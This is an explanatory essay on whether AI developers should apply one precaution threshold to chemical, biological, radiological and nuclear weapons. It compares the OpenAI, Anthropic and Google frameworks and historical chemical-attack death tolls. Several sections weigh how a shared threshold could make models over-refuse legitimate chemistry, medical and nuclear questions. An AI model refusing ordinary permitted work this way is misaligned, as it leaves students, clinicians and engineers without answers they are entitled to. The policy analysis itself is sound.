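# Whether chemical, radiological and nuclear risks warrant the same AI precaution as biological risk

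## The four weapon classes and the habit of grouping them

Governments and emergency services have long treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one kind of danger. Since 2023, AI developers and lawmakers have often done the same. They worry that a capable AI model could help people build or use such weapons when they otherwise could not, and they often write one rule for all four classes about when a model needs extra protection. But the four classes do harm in different ways and present attackers with different obstacles, so one level of precaution may not suit them all.

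### How each class does harm

A chemical weapon poisons people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997, covers any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently injure. Examples include chlorine and mustard gas, which armies used in the First World War, and the nerve agent sarin. A chemical agent cannot multiply, so the amount released limits the harm. Chemical attacks also tend to injure many more people than they kill, so casualties (dead and injured) and deaths need separate counts.

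A biological weapon infects people with a bacterium, a virus or another organism that causes disease. The organism multiplies inside the victim, and symptoms usually take days to appear. Some of these diseases also spread from person to person. Epidemiologists measure this transmissibility with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, but smallpox does, and an outbreak keeps growing without further attacks while R stays above 1.

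Toxins fall between these two classes. They are poisons that living organisms make, such as ricin from the castor bean and botulinum toxin from a bacterium. They harm people the way chemical weapons do, since they neither multiply nor spread from victim to victim. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention puts two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, under its strictest controls. A developer who wanted separate rules for chemistry and biology would have to decide where toxins go, and the answer depends on why the rules are separate. Toxins belong with chemicals if the reason is contagion, and with biology if the reason is that AI models are getting good at the life sciences.

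A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion, so that the radiation harms people or makes a place unusable. The best-known form is the "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with an ordinary explosive.

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting atomic nuclei in a chain reaction, and the larger types add energy from fusing light nuclei. It produces blast, heat and radiation on a scale that no other weapon approaches. Making one requires fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Radiological and nuclear weapons therefore share little besides radiation. Hospitals and factories hold radioactive sources, whereas few places hold fissile material, and states guard it.

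### From ABC to CBRN

Armies grouped these weapons before the term "CBRN" existed. In the 1940s and 1950s, English-speaking armies trained against "ABC" (atomic, biological, chemical) weapons, and from the 1960s against "NBC" weapons, with "nuclear" replacing "atomic". The R, for "radiological", was added in the 1990s amid fear of dirty bombs, and "CBRN" caught on around 1998 among people preparing for terrorist attacks. Canada's armed forces switched from NBC to CBRN in 2005. Some services have since added an E for explosives.

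The grouping made sense to the people who coined these terms because the weapons call for similar protective equipment and responders. A soldier under any of these attacks needs to keep contaminated air and dust away from the body, and a shelter with filtered air at higher pressure than the air outside helps against most of them. One unit can hold the suits, detectors and decontamination equipment. An AI developer needs to know how deadly each weapon is and how hard it is to make, and the grouping was never a judgement that the four are equal in either respect.

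Arms-control specialists made a similar complaint about a broader label, "weapons of mass destruction", well before the debate about AI. Panofsky (1998), in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, argued that grouping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together made each harder to control. He wrote that chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear weapons, weight for weight, and that "weapons of terror" might be a better name for them. He also found it odd that treaties ban the possession of chemical and biological weapons outright but allow five states to hold nuclear weapons, the most destructive of the three.

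*The End of "WMD"* (Cirincione, 2005) also criticized the phrase, announcing that a new edition of the Carnegie Endowment's handbook *Deadly Arsenals* would drop it because it confused officials and justified policies that more exact language would not support. The phrase also has no settled meaning. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) cites a 2006 survey by Seth Carus that found more than 40 definitions in circulation. One group of definitions equates the phrase with CBRN weapons, while another extends it to cyberattacks.

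*In Defense of 'WMD'*, an essay on the defence-policy website War on the Rocks, argues that the collective term has clear flaws but still matters because decisions about buying, deploying and using weapons depend on it. It also argues that replacing the term with "CBRN" solves some problems and makes others worse. These are reasonable points about military planning, where a word can commit a government to something. They give less support to using "CBRN" as a measure of what an AI model may safely do.

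### How the acronym reached AI policy

CBRN entered AI policy in 2023 by two routes, company commitments and a US executive order. On the company side, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first frontier safety frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members include both firms, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. More than a dozen leading developers have since published frameworks. The Forum lists three domains on which its members are converging, and it groups all four weapon classes into one of them, CBRN. The other two are advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways.

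The government route was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that pose a serious security risk or could easily be modified to pose one. (Dual-use knowledge or technology serves both legitimate work and weapons.) The order's first example of such a risk was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want a CBRN weapon. The definition depended on underlying capability, so a capable model met it even if its developer had already blocked the dangerous uses.

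The order grouped the four weapon classes when it defined the danger, but its reporting duties singled out biology. Companies had to report certain safety tests to the government, and until federal guidance on testing existed, the order listed which results they had to include. That list covered biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The reporting duty also began at 10^23 computing operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for other models.

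President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and his own June 2026 order tied the choice of covered models to their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The shared CBRN category has lasted longer in company policy and in some newer laws.

### Frameworks, bars and uplift

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do once a model has them. Its core is a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of capability in a domain, called the bar, the developer will add safeguards before releasing it or training it further. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who may use it, and protecting it from theft. The Frontier Model Forum separates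 this bar from the developer's later decision about whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough to go ahead.

Most developers describe the bar in terms of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. Suppose a developer gives the same harmless ten-step planning exercise to two groups of novices with basic technical schooling and no weapons expertise. The group with textbooks and a search engine gets three steps right, and the group that also has the AI model gets seven. The uplift is the difference, four steps. If the developer set its bar at four, it applies its safeguards.

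Suppose a year later a free model from another company lifts the first group to six steps. The original model now adds only one step to the tools of the day and falls below the bar, though it hasn't changed and still adds four steps to a baseline fixed at the start. Developers have disagreed about which comparison to make. In mid-2025, the Forum reported, Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon asked what a model added to tools people already had. The moving baseline has a weakness the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little to cross a bar but the total keeps rising.

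The Forum also lists the features that qualify a risk for inclusion in a framework: AI makes it worse than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. Its examples are chemical and biological, such as a low-skilled group making a known chemical agent or a highly skilled one developing a new biological agent. This is a sensible test, but the four weapon classes need not all pass it. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity criterion. It is much more doubtful that an AI model gives a terrorist group a credible path to one, because the group would still need fissile material.

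### What "the same precaution" can mean

People who say that chemical or nuclear risks deserve the same precaution as biological ones may be making any of three claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

"The same precaution" may mean the same bar for all four classes, but that bar could equalize either uplift or expected harm. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of carrying out an attack, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If the attack would kill 50 people, the model adds 0.005 expected deaths per person who tries. If it would kill 500,000, the same uplift adds 50 expected deaths. (Both death tolls are hypothetical.) A developer who wants equal expected harm across the classes will therefore need a lower capability bar for the deadlier weapon. The starting chance also matters, because doubling a chance that is practically zero leaves it practically zero, however deadly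 the weapon.

They may mean the same burden of proof. Test results are often unclear, and the burden of proof determines what happens then. A developer could add safeguards only if tests show that a model is dangerous, or add them unless tests show that it is safe. In biology, several companies have already followed the second, more cautious rule, adding safeguards although nobody had shown that their models gave dangerous help. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, multiple developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices with biological weapons.

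Demanding proof of danger leads developers to treat more dangerous capabilities as harmless (false negatives), while demanding proof of safety leads them to treat more harmless capabilities as dangerous (false positives). Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. If C is the cost of the safeguards, H the harm they would prevent and p the probability that the model really is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having once p exceeds C divided by H. When H is very large, a small suspicion is enough, but when H is modest and C is large, a developer can reasonably ask for evidence first. The same ambiguous test result can therefore justify safeguards for a contagious pathogen but not for an industrial poison.

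Finally, they may mean the same safeguards once a model has reached the bar. The burden on legitimate users differs by field, because a filter broad enough to catch every dangerous question about chemistry will also block questions from students, plant operators and poison-control staff. The benefits differ too, since a chatbot's refusal adds less where a field has strong defence layers, meaning barriers outside the model such as inspections, policing or vaccines. Panofsky observed that masks and protective clothing work quite well against chemical and biological weapons, and that vaccines help only if the defender knows which agent is coming. He saw almost no technical defence against nuclear weapons and trusted instead in strict control of the weapons and of fissile material.

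### Two worries about a shared bar

A shared threshold for precaution could be too strict for some domains. If developers set it to match the danger of an engineered pandemic, they will restrict questions about chemistry and radiation where the worst realistic outcome is far smaller, or where knowledge was never the main obstacle. Chemists, doctors and nuclear engineers would then lose useful answers. A shared threshold could also be too lax for biology. Developers may set it high enough to leave ordinary chemistry alone, and a model that offers real help with a contagious pathogen could then fall below it. Money spent on testing whether a model can explain reactor physics also cannot be spent on biology.

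A shared bar set at the level that suits biology removes the danger of underprotection but makes overprotection as bad as it can be. Raising the bar reduces overprotection but brings back the danger of underprotection. Only separate bars, or a shared bar with separate burdens of proof, could reduce both problems. But someone would have to maintain separate rules and decide borderline cases such as toxins, and a mistake in one of those cases could leave a dangerous question under the lenient rule.

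It is also unclear how to rank the four classes. Panofsky's own order depended on the attacker. Between states, he ranked nuclear weapons first by a wide margin and considered chemical weapons relatively ineffective. For terrorists he reversed the order, because he thought nuclear terrorism was unlikely without a state sponsor or a stolen weapon, whereas chemical and "particularly biological" weapons were a clear danger. Biological weapons were the only class he rated as both a serious threat in terrorist hands and a possible rival to nuclear weapons in lethality, though he called that lethality undemonstrated and inherently uncertain. He was writing in 1998, three years after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas in Japan. His case against the collective label did not cover radiological weapons.

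## How developers and laws group the four domains

Companies and legislators have grouped the four weapon classes without an agreed way of ranking them. OpenAI set one shared threshold for all four in December 2023, but in April 2025 it kept a threshold only for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has since narrowed its list similarly. Google still uses a single CBRN heading, as does a second document that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules.

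### From a kind of harm to a bar

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with the size of the harm, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deaths and grave injuries count together, so an attack that killed 40 people and gravely injured 3,000 would qualify. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

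A capability has to pass five criteria before OpenAI makes it a "tracked category", with a bar, regular tests and promised safeguards:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the size given above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
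- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on this list, which also overlaps with the one the Frontier Model Forum published for the industry. Four of the criteria describe the danger itself, while measurability depends on what OpenAI can find out. A risk can fail that criterion because testers lack information, which is not evidence that the risk is small.

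For each tracked category, OpenAI writes a threat model (an account of how the harm would come about) and sets two thresholds. An AI model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

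Testing the High threshold directly would mean watching novices try to make weapons, so OpenAI relies mostly on proxies. It runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached the High threshold. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

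Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on October 30, 2026. The model scored 78.3 percent on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, just below the indicative threshold of 80 percent. Because safety training might hide some of the model's knowledge, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, which was 85.0 percent. After this adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risks together.

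A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft and to have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical rating applies the obligation during development, and in the 2025 text OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI relies heavily on restricted access for GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as its main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. OpenAI offers it only to organisations that can show a legitimate life-science mission and control over who uses it. A shared bar therefore doesn't require a developer to treat all users alike.

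### Biology tests that decide for chemistry

In a footnote to the joint category, OpenAI promised safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it judged that biological threats could be more severe. It would therefore prioritize biological tests and use them as the indicators for the whole category, including chemical threats.

If a model does very well on the biology tests but is mediocre at chemistry, OpenAI rates it High and holds its chemistry answers to the same standard. A model with the opposite profile, perhaps one that a company has trained mainly on chemical data, could offer real help with a chemical agent and still score below the indicative thresholds. General-purpose models learn from much the same scientific literature in both fields, so such large gaps are probably uncommon, but specialised models are a more serious worry. The Safety Advisory Group can consider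 any evidence, including a worrying chemistry result, but the footnote determines which tests OpenAI builds first and looks at most.

The Critical threshold focuses more on biology. OpenAI's example of a dangerous new threat is one comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent (CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention). OpenAI explains the term as high mortality and ease of transmission, and describes the resulting harm as millions of deaths. The part of the threshold about automated engineering covers only biological threats. A new chemical agent could still count under the other part, since the contagious agent is only an example, but it would have to be comparably dangerous without spreading between people.

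Grouping chemistry with biology also spares OpenAI from deciding whether chemical risk is severe enough for its own category. A separate category would require a plausible scenario in which an AI-assisted chemical attack killed or gravely injured thousands of people. In a joint category, biology can meet the severity criterion for both.

### How nuclear and radiological weapons lost their bar

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* put all four domains in a single CBRN category, which it tracked alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy, and applied the same four risk levels to all of them. A low-risk model was about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. A medium-risk model helped experts create a known threat. A high-risk model let someone with basic training create a known threat, or helped an expert develop a new one. A critical-risk model let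 anyone create a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do the engineering itself. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

OpenAI (2023) explained that it grouped risks partly for "operational efficiencies" and partly to keep the list of categories short. In the same passage, it argued for keeping some categories separate because capabilities in different fields may improve at different rates, and because separate categories allow each field to have its own experts, tests and mitigations. These reasons support separating nuclear physics from biology as strongly as they support separating CBRN from cybersecurity, but OpenAI grouped nuclear and biological risks together.

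Even so, biology shaped the shared bar from the start. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, and its example of a catastrophic new threat was a contagious agent, an example that reappeared in 2025. OpenAI also wrote that the high level called for drastic action especially in biology and chemistry, because their material requirements "are not as onerous". It described this difference between the classes in its explanatory notes but did not change the bar to reflect it.

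OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the announcement of the new version, placed nuclear and radiological capabilities among the "research categories", areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The framework itself explains that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI added that legal controls prevent anyone from fully studying nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

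The physical barriers make harm less plausible, since a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium, and so they support less precaution. Classification supports it less clearly. It may keep an attacker from the necessary knowledge, but it also keeps OpenAI from checking how much a model knows, and a developer that cannot check has less reason to be confident. OpenAI did not match each reason to a criterion it considered unmet, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision rested on low risk and how much on the difficulty of measuring it.

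After the change, OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about building nuclear or radiological weapons, and it tests whether they refuse. It also said it might heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could meaningfully enable a radiological threat or significantly speed up a nuclear one without detection. But it no longer rates these risks at each major release or promises to hold back a model that reaches a stated threshold.

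The explanation fits radiological weapons poorly, because a dirty bomb needs neither fissile material nor a classified design. About these weapons, OpenAI wrote only that its nuclear work informs its radiological work, and that it prioritizes nuclear research because nuclear risks are probably much more severe. That explains the order of its research, but not why radiological weapons should have no threshold. A likely reason is that a dirty bomb would be unlikely to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, but OpenAI did not make that argument.

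The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the thresholds that remained in the 2025 version, especially for cybersecurity, and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. That gap also matters for biology, where the Critical threshold is meant for threats that could kill millions, and OpenAI's only concrete commitment was to stop until it had a better answer.

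OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI saw the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, and that much of the old framework dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate the model Critical in cybersecurity. The rating of GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October still treated biology and chemistry as one category.

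### Anthropic's move from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made help with developing CBRN weapons one of the triggers for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards stricter than those Anthropic then applied to its models (Anthropic, 2024). Like OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic applied one trigger to all four classes of weapon.

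Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of March 2025, added a second CBRN threshold, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2, of May 2025, defines both thresholds (Anthropic, 2025). A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a CBRN weapon. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams, for instance by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work.

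Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards at CBRN-3 because many more people could then cause this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. It expected CBRN-4 to require a fourth level of safeguards, which it had not yet defined. It would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

Unlike CBRN-3, CBRN-4 suited nuclear weapons. A chatbot doesn't give a person with a science degree any fissile material, but a state programme may already have some or be working to produce it, and expert help could save the programme time.

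Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the version that took effect on July 8, the weapon thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, is for weapons that already exist, and the upper one, CB-2, is for new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, says that Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1.

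CB-1 has almost the same wording as CBRN-3, including the undergraduate science degree, but adds the condition that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic therefore narrowed the threshold both by dropping radiological and nuclear weapons and by excluding smaller chemical and biological attacks. It puts no number on "catastrophic" here, but elsewhere in the policy it describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A nerve-agent attack that killed a dozen people would have counted under CBRN-3 but would be hard to count under CB-1.

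CB-2 is defined more clearly, by events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that uses the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold also covers chemical weapons, but a chemical agent cannot spread by itself, so it is hard to see one causing as much harm as a pandemic, and in practice CB-2 is mostly about biology.

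Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, saying the change was "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, an outside service that monitors changes to company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification. The change may be more substantial, because replacing a world-leading specialist from design to deployment, as the new wording requires, sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts. A model that met the old threshold might therefore not meet the new one, but the new wording gives evaluators something more definite to test.

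The July version has no separate threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons. The closest is its threshold for automated research, where Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields in which fast progress could threaten international security. For now, however, Anthropic says it will evaluate only AI research under that threshold. Its separate rules for users cover concerns beyond the catastrophic risks in this policy. Anthropic's short version-history entry on the February rewrite describes new safety roadmaps and risk reports and links to a longer statement of its reasoning, but does not discuss the change of weapon classes.

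The safeguards at CB-1 are at least those of ASL-3. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft. At CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses. It recommends further protections for the whole industry, including security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND. It has not promised to meet those recommendations alone, because it thinks the world could be less safe if a cautious company paused while others carried on.

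### Google's single heading

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps all four classes together in one "critical capability level" for CBRN. A model reaches this level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which Google judges by working through reference scenarios.

Google puts all four domains under one rule, but the amount of help that counts as dangerous can differ from one weapon to another. The threshold depends on expected harm, so a model could reach it by slightly raising the chance of an engineered pandemic or by greatly raising the chance of a smaller attack. The weakness is that outsiders cannot tell from the definition how Google weighs a chemical scenario against a nuclear one.

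Version 3.1 also introduced a lower "tracked capability level" for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. A chemical or radiological attack with a limited death toll could fall here, so Google can keep such risks in the framework. At either level, Google must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model publicly. At the critical level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe.

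For the critical level, Google recommends the second RAND security level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google reasons that a stolen model could do great damage because defences against "certain CBRN threats" are hard to build, but that the attackers who would gain most from the model are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. The word "certain" implies that the four classes differ in how well people can defend against them.

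### What the laws changed

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both expect developers to document how they manage severe risks. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document returns to a CBRN heading that covers all four classes, and it includes accidents as well as attacks.

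The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The dollar threshold is hundreds of times lower than the one in OpenAI's own framework. A chemical attack that killed 60 people and injured 800 would exceed the legal document's threshold but fall below OpenAI's own, which is thousands dead or gravely injured.

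OpenAI has kept the capability thresholds it set in 2025, even though the harm is smaller. It divides CBRN capability into three tiers. The second has the same description as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, including the references to novices and 2021 tools, and the third matches the Critical threshold. Neither tier mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI repeats its reasons about classified knowledge and fissile material, and says it will continue developing threat models for both classes. The legal heading therefore restored the old grouping only in name.

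Anthropic also keeps legal definitions out of its main policy. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers numerical thresholds, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. At both companies, an attack can therefore count as catastrophic under the law but not under the company's own policy.

| Document | Weapon classes with a bar | Bar | Safeguards at the bar |
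|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | All four together | High: people with basic training can create a known threat, or experts a new one | No release unless safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical together, with biology tests as the indicator; nuclear and radiological under research only | High: novices can create a known threat. Critical: experts can create a highly dangerous new one, or the model can engineer a biological threat itself | High: security and misuse safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI defines them |
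| OpenAI, for legal compliance, 2026 | All four in the heading; only biological and chemical in the upper tiers | Same as April 2025 | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | All four together | CBRN-3: people with basic training. CBRN-4: moderately resourced state programmes | CBRN-3: ASL-3. CBRN-4: a fourth level, then undefined |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Biological and chemical together | CB-1: known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2: new weapons on the scale of COVID-19 | CB-1: ASL-3 or better. CB-2: the same over more uses |
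| Google, April 2026 | All four together | Critical: added expected harm at severe scale. Tracked: significant but not severe harm | Acceptable remaining risk before release; at the critical level also a safety case and stronger security |

### Different starting points

The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic (for CB-2) with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. All three baselines stay fixed as models improve, which avoids the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

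But a company may still use a moving baseline when it chooses its safeguards. Google considers what other publicly available models can do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its own safeguards remain stricter than the competitor's.

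OpenAI applies this rule to a whole capability area, and it treats biology and chemistry as one area. If a competitor released a model that was dangerous mainly in chemistry and had few safeguards, the rule, read literally, would let OpenAI consider looser safeguards for biology as well, even though the competitor's model had added little risk there. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but only if the people applying it assess the two fields separately.

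## What limits the death toll of a chemical attack

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all apply the same standard to chemical weapons as to biological ones. The main argument for a more lenient rule for chemical weapons is that the death toll of a chemical attack is limited. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so it can harm only the people whom the released material reaches, and the danger ends when the material disperses or breaks down. This argument doesn't establish how high the limit is, so we need to look at the history of chemical attacks.

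### The bounded-harm argument

A chemical attack cannot kill more people than are within reach of the release, or more than the number of lethal doses in the material released. The death toll is usually far below both limits, because most of the material drifts away or reaches people in doses too small to kill them.

The maximum death toll of repeated chemical attacks grows only in proportion to the number of attacks. If each attack can kill at most 50 people, ten can kill at most 500. The attacker also needs new material each time, and each attempt gives the police another chance to stop them. If the police have a one in four chance of stopping the attacker before each attack, and an arrest ends the campaign, the attacker will carry out at most three attacks on average (0.75 divided by 0.25), however many they planned. Expected deaths are then at most 150. This limit does not apply to a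 contagious disease, because its victims infect other people without any further work by the attacker.

The arithmetic depends on the attacks being similar. Attackers can learn, so a later attack may be larger than the first. If k attacks happened on the same day, they could kill more than k times as many people as one, because they could use up the hospital beds and antidotes that would have saved victims of a single attack. But people who know what is coming can protect themselves, so later attacks may kill fewer people.

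AI also adds a complication, because the k attacks could come from many different attackers. If a widely used model helped a thousand people, arresting one of them would not stop the others. Total deaths would still grow only in proportion to the number of attacks, but the bounded-harm argument does not limit that number.

### What armies have done with chemical weapons

The First World War is the longest test of repeated chemical attacks, by armies that had whole industries supplying them and did not have to evade police. On April 22, 1915, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine against unprotected soldiers near Ypres in Belgium. The historian Simon Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (2015), estimates that between 800 and 1,400 died and says the Allies inflated the number to 5,000 for propaganda. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World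 War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) gives more than 1,000 dead and about 4,000 wounded. On Jones's figures, the attack killed five to nine people per tonne of chlorine.

Later chlorine attacks did much less. The Germans released the gas nine more times during the month-long battle, but British soldiers with crude mouth pads held on, and the Germans gained only a few short stretches of trench. When the British used chlorine at Loos that September, more than 2,500 of their own men went to hospital as gas cases, most of them more frightened than badly hurt. The gas reportedly killed seven British soldiers and no Germans, who all had masks. Britain began issuing a much better mask in autumn 1916, and within five months every British soldier at the front had one.

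Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in 1917, injured even soldiers wearing masks because it burned the skin, but it killed only a small share of its victims. Of the 2,143 British soldiers admitted to medical stations after the first bombardment, 95 died, or about 4 percent. The attack still left the British guns almost silent for two days. An army may value a weapon that disables many people and kills few, but a frontier safety framework that counts deaths would rate it much lower.

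Estimates of gas deaths in the First World War differ by a factor of five. Simon Jones gives about half a million casualties and 18,000 deaths, while Fitzgerald gives more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. Russia probably explains much of the gap. In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Van der Kloot and Sparrow discussed a total of 90,198 deaths, 62 percent of them Russian. Without the Russian deaths, the total is about 34,000. Jones's casualty figure is also very close to the 496,000 that Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, gives for just the countries with dependable data, which are France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Faith calls even these data "inherently inaccurate".

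On either estimate, gas caused a small share of the deaths. Jones's estimate of 18,000 deaths is less than 0.2 percent of battlefield deaths, and Fitzgerald's 90,000 is about 1 percent of the 9 to 10 million people who died in the war. The warring countries produced more than 124,000 tons of gas, so even the higher estimate comes to less than one death per ton.

Deaths among soldiers with masks are a poor guide to deaths among civilians, though. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq. A table by Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), a British group, gives about 5,000 deaths for the 1988 attacks in Kurdistan. The table draws partly on Wikipedia, so this figure is rough, and other estimates for Halabja start at a little over 3,000. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Many governments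 blamed the Syrian state, which denied responsibility. The SGR table lists 3,600 casualties and between 400 and 1,400 deaths for Ghouta.

Halabja and Ghouta fit the bounded-harm argument in that neither attack went on to kill people in other towns. But the limit on deaths was in the thousands, and the obstacles to repeating the attacks were weak. Iraq had factories, an air force and control of its own police. It also used gas repeatedly in its war with Iran, for which the table gives about 20,000 deaths, with a question mark.

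### Insurgents, terrorists and criminals

Attackers without state backing have killed far fewer people. The best-known count specific to these weapons is POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors), a database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database, which then held 517 events from 1990 to 2017. A newer START database, described in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), runs to June 2024 and holds 593 events, including plots that never became attacks. The agents used in its 284 attacks and attempted attacks caused 546 known deaths and at least 5,845 injuries. These totals cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but more than four-fifths of the attacks and attempts used a chemical agent.

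The recorded deaths average about two per attack. The agent itself is known to have killed people in only 65 of the 284 attacks. The true totals are probably higher, because Binder could not establish the number of deaths in 28 attacks or injuries in 38.

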